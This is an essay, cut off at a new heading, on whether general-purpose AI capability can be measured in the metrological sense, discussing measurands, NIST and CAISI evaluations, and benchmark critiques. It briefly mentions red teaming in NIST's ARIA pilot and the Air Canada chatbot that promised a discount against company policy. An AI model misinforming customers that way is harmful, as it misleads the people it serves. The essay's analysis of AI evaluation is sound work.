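# Measuring general-purpose AI without a defined measurand

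## What a measurand is and why metrology asks for one first

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Many countries have a national measurement institute, a state body that maintains the country's measurement standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom. For decades, such institutes tested AI one task at a time. NIST now also evaluates general-purpose AI, which are models that people can use for many different tasks, including ones the makers never listed.

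Suppose a ministry asks one of these institutes how capable a certain model is. The rules of their profession require the staff to write down which quantity they intend to measure, called the measurand, before they run any tests. "How capable" does not name a quantity, because it doesn't specify the tasks or the conditions. A line of text is enough to define the length of a steel bar, but there is no agreed way to define the capability of a model that drafts contracts, debugs software and explains organic chemistry, and it is not obvious that there could be one.

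### The rules and where they come from

The rules are in two documents. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines the terms, and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) explains how to work out and state the doubt that remains about a result. Both are maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members are eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and the standards organisation ISO. The definition in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.2 metrology* covers every field of application, so it does not exclude AI, although the GUM deals mainly with physical quantities.

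According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed in January to put a final draft of the VIM's fourth edition to its member organisations. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July. In early November, BIPM's *JCGM Publications* page still listed only the third edition under the VIM heading, so that edition's definitions appear to stand for now. The minutes also report that the working group in charge of the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025, which concluded, among other things, that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

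JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as the process of obtaining by experiment one or more values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. According to a note to the entry, measurement first requires a description of the quantity detailed enough for the result's intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that follows the procedure under stated conditions.

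A measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured", according to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*. The previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". JCGM changed the wording because the quantity being measured may not be the one intended. For example, if the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but the workshop is at 23 °C, the rod will be slightly too long because steel expands as it warms. Similarly, connecting a voltmeter to a battery can lower the battery's voltage. In both cases, the metrologist measures the quantity that is present and calculates the intended one from it. This is possible only because the law that connects the two is known: how steel expands with temperature, or how the voltage divides between the internal resistances of the battery and the voltmeter.

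Naming a subject does not specify a quantity. Chemists sometimes use the name of a substance as if it were the measurand, which JCGM calls erroneous. Sodium is a substance, while the concentration of sodium ions in the blood plasma of a given person at a given time is a quantity. This example comes from ISO's *Quantities and units*, an online copy of the VIM's first chapter. By that standard, "reasoning" and "coding" do not yet specify quantities either.

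How much detail the definition of a measurand needs depends on the accuracy the user needs. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current text of the GUM, gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. If the user needs its length to the nearest millimetre, "the length of the bar" is enough. For the nearest micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), the definition must also specify the temperature and air pressure, and perhaps how the bar rests on its supports. The definition should be complete enough that the measurand has a single value for the purpose at hand.

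Some phenomena have no single value, however carefully one describes them. For these, JCGM allows a set of measurands. If the phenomenon is a spread of values, or varies with a parameter such as time, the metrologist specifies the quantities that describe the spread or variation. Evaluators therefore don't have to reduce an AI model's abilities to one number to satisfy the GUM. A profile of twenty numbers would be acceptable in principle, as long as each had its own specification.

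### A hole that is not quite round

Every definition of a measurand leaves out some detail, which limits how precisely the measurand can be measured. JCGM uses the term definitional uncertainty for the part of measurement uncertainty that results "from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". It is the lowest uncertainty achievable in practice for that measurand, even with a better instrument.

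Mari (2006), in *On the Measurand Definition*, explains the idea with the diameter of a bore, a hole in a piece of metal. A perfect circle has one diameter, but no physical hole is perfectly circular, so its width depends on the direction of measurement. In an invented example, a machinist measures a bore with a caliper in many directions and gets readings from 20.00 to 20.04 mm. The machinist blames the caliper and repeats the measurements with a much finer instrument. The new readings have an extra decimal place but still range from about 20.00 to about 20.04 mm. They vary because the hole's width varies and "the diameter" does not specify which width to measure.

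The arithmetic shows how little the new instrument buys. Independent contributions to uncertainty combine through their squares:

u² = u_def² + u_inst²

where u_def is the definitional part and u_inst the instrument's part, both as standard deviations. If every width between 20.00 and 20.04 mm is equally likely, u_def is 0.04 divided by the square root of 12, about 0.0115 mm. Let the caliper contribute 0.010 mm. The total is then 0.0153 mm. An instrument ten times better brings the total down to 0.0116 mm, and a perfect one would leave it at 0.0115 mm. From there on, the only way to improve the result is to improve the definition.

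"Diameter" could mean the largest distance across the bore, which is 20.04 mm, the smallest, which is 20.00 mm, or the average over all directions, say 20.02 mm. Any of these definitions removes the spread, but each defines a different quantity and so gives a different value. Mari asks what could make one choice better than another. If the choice is pure convention, the difference between the largest and smallest widths would be an equally good definition of diameter.

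Mari answers that a definition is justified by what it lets people infer. Suppose the bore is a cylinder and the question is whether a piston will pass through it. Then it makes sense to define the cylinder's inner diameter as its smallest width and the piston's outer diameter as its largest. If the inner diameter is larger than the outer diameter, the piston will pass through, and anyone can check this by trying. With the invented figures, a round piston 20.01 mm wide will jam in the bore, although someone using the average diameter of 20.02 mm would have predicted a fit.

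The definition of the bore's diameter is incomplete relative to a geometrical model of the hole. A strict operationalist, who holds that a quantity is nothing more than the outcome of the operation that measures it, would say that the bore has many diameters and that no definition is incomplete. Mari points out that people seldom hold to this view. They want "diameter" to mean the same thing from one workshop to the next, and they already have a geometrical model of the hole in mind.

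### Accuracy on graduate science questions

"Accuracy on graduate science questions", a phrase that could easily appear in a report on an AI model, sounds far more definite than "capability". To make it a measurand, someone would still have to specify at least the following.

1. The items. Which questions, from which sciences, in what proportions? And is the measurand the accuracy on exactly these questions, or on all questions of the kind, with these as a sample? The second reading needs a task distribution, that is, a stated population of tasks together with the weight each one gets.
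2. The prompt. This includes the instructions around each question, any worked examples, and whether the model has to answer at once or may reason at length first.
3. The tools. A model with a search engine may find an answer that it could not have worked out, and one that can run code will make fewer slips in arithmetic.
4. The number of attempts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 60% chance of getting any given question right on each independent try. With one try per question its expected accuracy is 60%. If it gets three tries and the testers require at least two correct answers, the figure is about 65%. If one correct answer in three is enough, it is about 94%.
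5. The scoring. Choosing from four options differs from writing out an answer, and somebody has to decide what to do with refusals, and with correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

Under the VIM, specifying a measurand also requires describing the state of the object that carries the quantity. For a model, this would mean at least the exact version and its settings.

The accuracy required determines how far down the list one has to go, as with the steel bar. A rough specification may be enough to show that one model gets 90% of the questions right and another 30%. If the gap is a single percentage point, the wording of the prompt could account for all of it. JCGM warns that an inadequate specification can lead laboratories to disagree about what is ostensibly the same quantity. Two teams could therefore publish different accuracies for the same model on the same questions, without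 either having made a mistake, because one allowed three attempts and the other allowed one.

Metrologists call conditions like these, which affect the result but are not what is being measured, influence quantities. Mari describes two ways to treat them, using the example of temperature when measuring the length of a metal rod. One can leave temperature out of the definition and accept a larger uncertainty, or include it, so that the measurand becomes "length at 20 °C". The second option reduces the uncertainty but takes more work, because one must also measure the temperature, and that measurement has its own influence quantities. AI testers can similarly report accuracy over a range of reasonable prompts, with a wide interval, or accuracy under one exact prompt, with a narrow one. The narrow interval looks better, but the result may be less useful to someone who will never type that prompt.

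### Which properties count as quantities

Even a complete specification of a measurand does not determine what kind of number the measurement produces. Measurement theorists commonly sort properties into four types by which comparisons make sense for them.

| Type | What one can meaningfully compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Ratios, differences and order | Length: 4 m is twice 2 m |
| Interval | Differences and order | Celsius temperature: 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C |
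| Ordinal | Order only | Pain on a scale from zero to five |
| Nominal | Only whether two things are the same or different | Colour of a paint sample |

The third edition of the VIM has no separate entries for ratio and interval quantities, but both fall under its general definition. In ISO's copy of the text, a quantity is a property with a magnitude that one can express as a number together with a reference. The reference may be a unit, a measurement procedure, or a reference material. Ordinal properties therefore also count as quantities, even though they have no units and their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Nominal properties have no magnitude, so measurement in the VIM's sense does not apply to them.

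AI capability could still be a quantity under the VIM even if we could only rank models by it, and never say by how much one exceeds another, provided that a conventional procedure defined the ranking. But the VIM recognises no algebraic operations among ordinal quantities, so averages of such values, or statements that one model improved twice as much as another, would not be valid.

The share of questions a model answers correctly comes from counting, so a model that scores 80% gave twice as many correct answers as one that scores 40%. This does not show that it has twice the scientific ability, or even that "twice the ability" means anything.

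### From a score to an ability

Measuring AI starts to differ from measuring steel at the step from the count to the ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Readers of the scores usually care about something more abstract, such as mathematical reasoning or scientific knowledge. Psychologists and educational testers call such a property a construct, and they use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

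In the VIM's terms, the benchmark score is the quantity actually measured, and the construct is the quantity people intended to measure. The workshop has the same problem when it measures the rod at 23 °C but wants its length at 20 °C, and it corrects the result using a known coefficient of expansion. No established equation converts a score of 80% on two hundred science questions into a value for scientific ability, and to write one, someone would first have to define what values scientific ability can take. Until then, evaluators have to argue for construct validity instead of applying a correction, and that argument can be strong or weak.

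Metrology offers a way around this, because some measurands exist only as the result of a standard test. Rockwell hardness, which the VIM lists among the ordinal quantities, is one of these procedure-defined measurands, and *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* says that changing any one test parameter usually changes the result. The score on a benchmark with its prompt, tools, attempts and scoring all fixed could also be a procedure-defined measurand, with a definition that any laboratory could follow. It would describe only performance on that test. Anyone drawing conclusions about the model's other work would have to show separately, as with the piston and the cylinder, that the score predicts it.

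## What measurement institutes specify when they test AI

In the late 1960s NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, began evaluating computer systems that match fingerprints. By 2021 it had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a planning draft for a workshop that June. It tested speech processing, document search, handwriting recognition, video analysis and robots. It mostly measured accuracy, or robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when conditions such as background noise change. Each evaluation covered one kind of task, which made it possible to define a measurand.

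### An error rate at a fixed threshold

A fingerprint matcher scores how similar two prints are. The operator picks a threshold and treats every pair that scores above it as a match. A miss is a pair from the same finger that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a pair from different fingers that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The error rate therefore changes with the threshold, and reporting it without the threshold is as incomplete as reporting a single diameter for a bore that is not quite round.

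Testers can repair the description by fixing the rate of false alarms and measuring the rate of misses. NIST's evaluation software includes a metric of this form. In an invented example, the testers set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of prints from different fingers gives a false alarm. They then run 10,000 pairs from the same finger, and the matcher misses 30. The estimated miss rate p and its standard uncertainty u are

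p = 30 / 10,000 = 0.30%

u = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.003 × 0.997 / 10,000) ≈ 0.055 percentage points

If the trials are independent, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.4%. Four times as many trials would halve u. Unlike the machinist's finer instrument, the extra trials would improve the measurement, because the definition leaves little unspecified.

A fingerprint matcher's error rate depends on the prints used, since clean prints from an office scanner are easier to match than smudges from a crime scene. A single rate for a mixed population can also hide a much higher rate for one group, and NIST has run tests that quantify such demographic differences in face recognition. The threshold adds some uncertainty because testers set it from a limited number of pairs. But a specification can list all of these conditions, and the two prints in each pair either came from the same finger or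 did not.

The result is also useful for prediction, which was Mari's test of a good definition. If 50,000 honest travellers a day arrive at a border gate that uses this matcher at this threshold, the operator should expect it to reject 100 to 200 of them, provided that the travellers and scanners resemble those in the test.

Some of NIST's tasks were less tightly specified than fingerprint matching. In Multimedia Event Detection, systems first computed descriptions of the videos in a collection, then used those descriptions to search for events that users defined. NIST expected the descriptions to be general enough for unplanned searches later. So a measurand can leave much of the content open, as long as the kinds of input and output and the scoring stay fixed, and the testers say how they choose the events. With a general-purpose model, all of these vary from one use to the next.

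### What NIST thought in 2021

The glossary of the 2021 draft defines an AI system as one "that can be applied to a specific AI task". An evaluation is a set of experiments whose documentation defines the task, and a metric is, loosely, a function that assigns a number or a category to each possible output of the system. NIST meant these definitions only for that document, but under them every evaluation needs a defined task. The definition of a metric is easy to satisfy for a matcher, which can only answer "match" or "no match". It is harder to satisfy for a chatbot, which can output any text, because someone has to decide how to score each one.

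NIST did not believe it was possible to develop a single, meaningful metric or method for measuring all of AI "as we currently know it", mainly because AI has many applications, each in many settings, and because a system has several properties that one may want to measure. NIST added that it could not cover every application even with great effort, and that it would develop evaluations where the need was greatest.

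This is an informed judgement by people with decades of practice, but it appears in a paragraph of disclaimers, without a supporting argument. It also concerns AI as a whole, which in June 2021 meant fingerprint matchers, warehouse robots, translation programs and much else, most of it built for one job. A common scale for a matcher and a robot may well be meaningless, since neither can attempt the other's task. Today's general-purpose models can all attempt the same tasks, so they can at least be compared. But NIST's point about the variety of applications is stronger now, because a single model can have that many different uses.

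The draft's remarks on trustworthiness suggest how NIST might have treated capability. NIST described trustworthiness as complex, because it has components such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and as contextual, because the importance of each component depends on where people use the system. If capability is similar, no single set of weights for its components is correct, and "capability" refers to a family of quantities, one for each context, though NIST did not draw that conclusion.

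### Guidance for people who test general-purpose models

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models, the most advanced at a given time. CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote in a post on its research blog, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. They give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy at answering maths problems.

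The post lists open questions, several of which bear on general capability: how far results from one domain apply in another, how practitioners can compare or combine the results of different evaluations, and how well measures of general-purpose problem solving predict performance on specific tasks. In the last question, Keller and colleagues assume that such measures exist. They also ask how to distinguish a model's best or worst performance from its average reliability. These are different measurands, and a model could rank first on one and last on another.

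In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. It covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is for the technical staff who run evaluations, and they choose the objective. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI conceded that such evaluations cannot meet every objective, and recommended them mainly for organisations short of time, expertise or money. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical methods, which NIST tried out on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

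The guidance with the widest backing is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. The network began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build.

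The network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the construct, and then check that the test measures it. The definition should be precise, operational (a tester can follow it as instructions), and explicit about what it covers and leaves out. The network's example of a construct is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which still needs a good deal of specification, as the previous section showed.

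A further rule is that evaluators should measure the parts of a construct separately, or at least make sure that one part does not distort the result for another. If a model works out the right answer to a chemistry question but fails because it put the answer in the wrong format, the score mixes chemistry with following instructions, and a tester interested in chemistry has to separate the two. This is manageable for chemistry questions, but for general capability the tester would need a list of the parts, which the network does not supply. In practice the rule pushes evaluators towards many narrow scores, which has drawn its own objections.

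Fair comparison also involves a choice between two measurands. The network advises evaluators always to score different models' outputs in the same way, but the way they produce those outputs can depend on what they want to measure. To see how models respond to a given prompt, evaluators should use the same prompt for all of them. To find out what each model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt, because one that suits one model may understate what another can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

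The network acknowledges that evaluators who decide to grade with software come under pressure to choose constructs that software can grade, and may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they wanted to know. It advises them to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Its document leaves out a good deal, including tests of how much AI helps people, most questions specific to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who follows the advice will have a well-documented score for a well-defined construct, but will still need to justify any conclusions about the model's other abilities.

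### Three scenarios and a tree of scores

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is NIST's most ambitious attempt to combine small observations into a broad score. NIST (2025) reported on a pilot in which outside teams submitted applications for one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary restrictions, and in Pathfinder, it had to give factual travel advice. NIST tested the applications with prepared prompts, with people who tried to make them break their rules (red teaming), and with people who used them realistically (field testing).

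These scenarios stand in for larger concerns. Keeping a plot twist secret, for instance, represents protecting privileged content such as personal data. The substitution is convenient because nobody is harmed if the application fails. But it must be justified, since an application that doesn't reveal what happens in the last episode of *Friends* might still reveal somebody's medical history.

NIST combined the results in what it calls a measurement tree. The bottom level consists of answers to individual questions, from both trained annotators who read the conversations and the people who took part in them. The tree combines these answers into a score for each type of testing, then combines those scores into a single score for the target construct, which in the published examples is validity and reliability. Scores run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

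One meal-planning application scored 6.30 with prepared prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, and its overall score was 6.30. In all three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of its three component scores. A plain average would have given the meal planner 4.16. The maximum is useful to someone concerned about the worst result, and the average to someone interested in typical behaviour, so the rule for combining scores is part of the definition of the measurand.

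NIST warned that comparisons between the three examples are not meaningful, because each comes from a different application and a different task. Although all three scores have the same name and ten-point scale and come from the same kind of tree, the meal planner's score of 6.30 does not show that it is less reliable than the spoiler application, which scored 4.29.

The pilot also departed from the metrologists' rule that the measurand must be defined first, because NIST decided which questions would count towards the construct only after testing. In future, NIST plans to decide this at the design stage, explore weights for the indicators, and develop ways to carry uncertainty up the tree. Some of that uncertainty comes from the annotators. Before calibration, they answered 741 times whether the application had broken its rules, and in 111 cases (about 15%) they could not tell, whereas in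 fingerprint testing the testers know the right answer in advance.

### Narrow tasks by the hundred

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests large vision language models, general-purpose models that handle images as well as text. The tests cover only a narrow part of what these models can do. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three are image-analysis tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

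Outside organisations do much of the specifying. A data provider supplies a dataset from its own field and a meaningful task to perform on it, and receives careful measurements of how leading models do. In its road map, NIST (2026) planned to expand the programme to on the order of hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. For each model, it will publish the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. This comes close to specifying a measurand in the strict sense for each task. The road map includes a leaderboard but no rule for combining the tasks into an overall score.

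Once NIST has hundreds of these tests, a model's average score across them would depend on who volunteered data and which volunteers NIST chose. In the early phases, NIST will consider how easy a test is to integrate and how much impact it might have. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of ten image tests and 40% on each of ten language tests, for an average of 60%. If ten more laboratories contribute image tests and the model scores 80% on those too, its average rises to about 67%, although the model has not changed. To turn the average into a measurand, someone would have to specify a task distribution.

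Later work at the centre has also kept to particular fields and questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported on DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. (CAISI appears as CAISSI on NIST's pages from this period.) NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) covers studies of how much AI improves what people can do.

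### An assessment that each organisation builds for itself

AITE lets data owners define tasks, and in August 2026 NIST proposed letting organisations design the whole assessment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents NIST's draft method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The method starts from an organisation's own objectives and produces an assessment called a TEVV-Athlon. The organisation tests a system through a set of Events and Tools. These yield data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

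*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages in the procedure: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters would first state what it needs to know, such as how often a letter leaves out a medication. It would then define the measurements, carry them out, and determine what conclusions the results support. An insurer that wants the same model to sort claims would go through the same stages but arrive at a different assessment.

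A TEVV-Athlon has no common programme, unlike an athletics decathlon, in which everybody competes in the same ten events and a fixed table converts each performance into points. Each organisation gets an answer suited to its own decision, but the hospital's result and the insurer's result are not comparable, even though they concern the same model. Neither result is a value of the model's general capability, and NIST does not present the framework as a way to obtain one.

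### Why the institutes work this way

NIST's main reason has hardly changed since 2021. In its TEVV-Athlon announcement, it again cited the great variety of AI uses and the differences in evaluation requirements between fields. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American standards body ANSI, describes the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

Another reason is that both AI and the ways of testing it are changing fast. NIST's outline for an international standard on AI testing therefore proposed an overarching framework and declined to prescribe particular methods. A detailed standard might be out of date by the time the committees approved it.

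The institutes also want evaluations to inform decisions. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises advice from its French counterpart, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should begin by asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This resembles the metrologists' rule that the intended use of a result determines how detailed the definition of the measurand needs to be. The advice favours narrow measurands, since a hospital's decision about discharge letters seldom depends on a model's skill at unrelated tasks such as chess. UK AISI also hopes that agreement on methods will make evaluations from different countries easier to compare.

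Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Marks reports that NIST discusses the law in the TEVV-Athlon draft and warns that a system tuned to do well on a benchmark may not do as well in the real world. A single official number for capability would be an obvious target, but so is any prominent benchmark. The law is therefore more a reason to use several kinds of test than a reason to reject a general measure.

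These are all good reasons for an institute to test particular uses, but they do not show that general capability is unmeasurable. An institute with a limited budget and clients who have specific decisions to make would choose narrow tests even if a sound general measure existed, just as a doctor who suspects anaemia orders a blood count rather than a full physical examination. The long record of narrow testing is therefore weak evidence on whether such a measure is possible, though it is much better evidence on what an institute can defend when somebody challenges a result.

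### CAISI's number for overall capability

One part of NIST, CAISI, does publish a general number. The summary table in its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, listed the accuracy on each benchmark but no combined score. By May 2026, CAISI had added a row of combined scores in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, with 1260 ± 28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek's model (CAISI, 2026). It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

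The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

θ is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that a statistical model infers from the pattern of scores. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale that resembles chess ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro multiply them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should then succeed about 93% of the time. This is an interval scale, like Celsius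 temperature, so GPT-5.5 is not 1.6 times as capable, and even the differences mean something only if the statistical model fits.

To get this number, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, fixed the software and computing budget for tests that involve agents, and gave equal weight to five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. A comparison between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows that the weights affect the result.

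| Domain | Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 63% | 46% |
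| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

Opus 4.6 leads by 199 points overall. Its advantage comes from cyber tasks, software and abstract reasoning. The two models are about level in science, and DeepSeek's is slightly ahead in mathematics, although some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. These scores give a laboratory that needs help only with science and mathematics no reason to prefer Opus 4.6. Equal weights for the five domains are a reasonable convention, but CAISI could have chosen others, and the ± 28 does not account for how different weights would change the result.

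It also doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model looked about as capable as two-month-old models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but on CAISI's tests it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's set is arguably fairer, because it included tests that were not public and CAISI had committed to it beforehand. Even so, the estimate of how far the model lagged changed by six months depending on which tasks represented capability.

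CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 has a chapter titled "Overall Capabilities", which gives a combined score from 15 benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software, science and knowledge, and mathematics. The score no longer includes abstract reasoning, which counted for a fifth of the total in May. CAISI also fitted a separate score for cyber tasks alone. GLM-5.2 scored level with a model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. CAISI tested Kimi K3 together with the British institute and gave it a combined score for cyber tasks only, because the way the model was hosted restricted the tests they could run.

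The combined score is defensible as a procedure-defined measurand, like Rockwell hardness, because anyone with access to the same models, tasks, settings and weights could repeat the calculation. But a hardness test stays useful for decades because its procedure doesn't change, and CAISI can't keep its procedure fixed for long. Leading models already score between 95% and 100% on its mathematics benchmarks, which makes them hard to tell apart, so it has to add harder tasks. Item response theory can put old and new tasks on one scale if some models have attempted both. The scale keeps its meaning only if both sets of tasks measure the same underlying ability, and CAISI assumes this when it fits the model.

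## Whether a property can be measured before it is defined

CAISI specifies a procedure for computing its combined score, but it has not defined overall capability apart from that procedure. Many critics of AI benchmarks doubt that anyone could define it independently.

1. Nobody can measure a quantity without first specifying it.
2. To specify a model's general capability, one would need a list of the tasks and conditions that it covers. People keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, so the list is never complete.
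3. General capability is therefore not a measurand, and a number published under that name is the value of some other quantity, such as accuracy on nine benchmarks.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But scientists in other fields have measured things they could not yet define, and some industries rely on numbers defined only by a test procedure.

### Three versions of the argument

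In the slides *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, Mari (2026) asks whether the "quality of behaviour" of a learning system is a well-defined measurand. The answer depends on the class of system.

| Class | Examples | Is the measurand well defined? | State of the measurement problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: traditional classifiers and regressions | Character recognition, spam filters | Yes | Solved or well known |
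| B: generative systems that answer one request at a time | Translation, summarisation | Not so well | Partially solved, hard |
| C: conversational systems | Chatbots | Not so well | Unsolved, very hard |

Testers of a spam filter have a correct label for every message, though they still have to watch for unrepresentative training data and for spam that changes over time. Competent judges may disagree about which of two translations is better. BLEU, a common metric, avoids this disagreement by scoring a translation on its closeness to a professional human one, which makes one translator's choices the standard. The quality of a chatbot's reply also depends on the conversation so far, and Mari knew of no benchmark designed for that. The LMArena leaderboard ranks chatbots without defining quality. People vote for which of two chatbots they prefer, and the leaderboard converts their votes into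 chess-style ratings.

Even within class A, metrologists have not agreed whether "measurement" should cover nominal properties, such as the label a classifier assigns (*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, 2025). The dispute does not affect a classifier's error rate, because that rate is a proportion.

Mari's classes mostly track how hard it is to score an answer, which is a different problem from the missing list of tasks. The same chatbot can solve an equation, where the answer is right or wrong, and console a widower, where people may never agree on what a good answer is. Mari also calls class C problems unsolved, which leaves open the possibility that someone will solve them.

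The missing list is central to the best-known version of the argument, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, describes their work as a central reference point. The 2021 paper's title comes from a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, among other rooms, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

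Raji and colleagues compare the museum with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated these two influential benchmarks as measures of general progress in vision and in language understanding. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and cut them to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. ImageNet took its categories from 12 branches of WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

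"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that a bigger benchmark would not help, because it would still cover only a limited set of tasks. The paper recommends benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader capabilities. It also cites the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's warning against averaging accuracy across tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more, so a one-point gain does not mean the same thing in both tasks.

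A small sample can be enough to measure a very large population, so the museum comparison is weaker than it seems. A random poll of 1,000 voters gives a party's support to within about three percentage points, whether the country has one million voters or a hundred million. Pollsters can do this because they can say who the voters are and pick them at random. GLUE's creators had no list of all language tasks to sample from, so they chose tasks that colleagues found interesting. The strong part of the objection is therefore that nobody has defined the population of tasks. This applies even more to today's general-purpose models, because Raji and colleagues were discussing claims about a single skill, such as vision.

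Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that people who decide whether to deploy a model should give up general metrics. They call for a new discipline, model metrology, whose tests would be constrained (experts in the field state the limits a system must respect), dynamic (software keeps generating new cases) and easy for customers to run on their own models.

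Saxon and colleagues' main example is Air Canada, which had to pay a customer a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised against company policy. They presume that the chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and point out that GPT-3.5 was close to the best of its time on a large set of general benchmarks. The airline could have written down its rules, used another model to simulate difficult customers (a child pranking the system, a stranded traveller, someone fishing for a discount) and checked every reply against the rules.

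That test would surely have served the airline better than a general score. Still, one incident is weak evidence against general scores. A fingerprint matcher's miss rate predicts how many travellers a border gate will reject, though not which ones. A general score might likewise predict how often chatbots across a thousand companies break the rules. Saxon and colleagues believe that general evaluations fail to predict performance in many applications, though they accept that a benchmark often predicts results on similar tests of the same task. How far a benchmark's predictions extend beyond similar tests is an empirical question.

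Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) had already compared benchmarks with scientific instruments in *Metrology for AI*, which urged researchers to state a benchmark's procedure, precision and resolution (the smallest difference it can detect). Their example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers routinely compared systems on such datasets without checking whether the differences in score exceeded the dataset's resolution. These proposals improve benchmarks, but a benchmark with a known resolution still needs a measurand.

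### How temperature became a quantity

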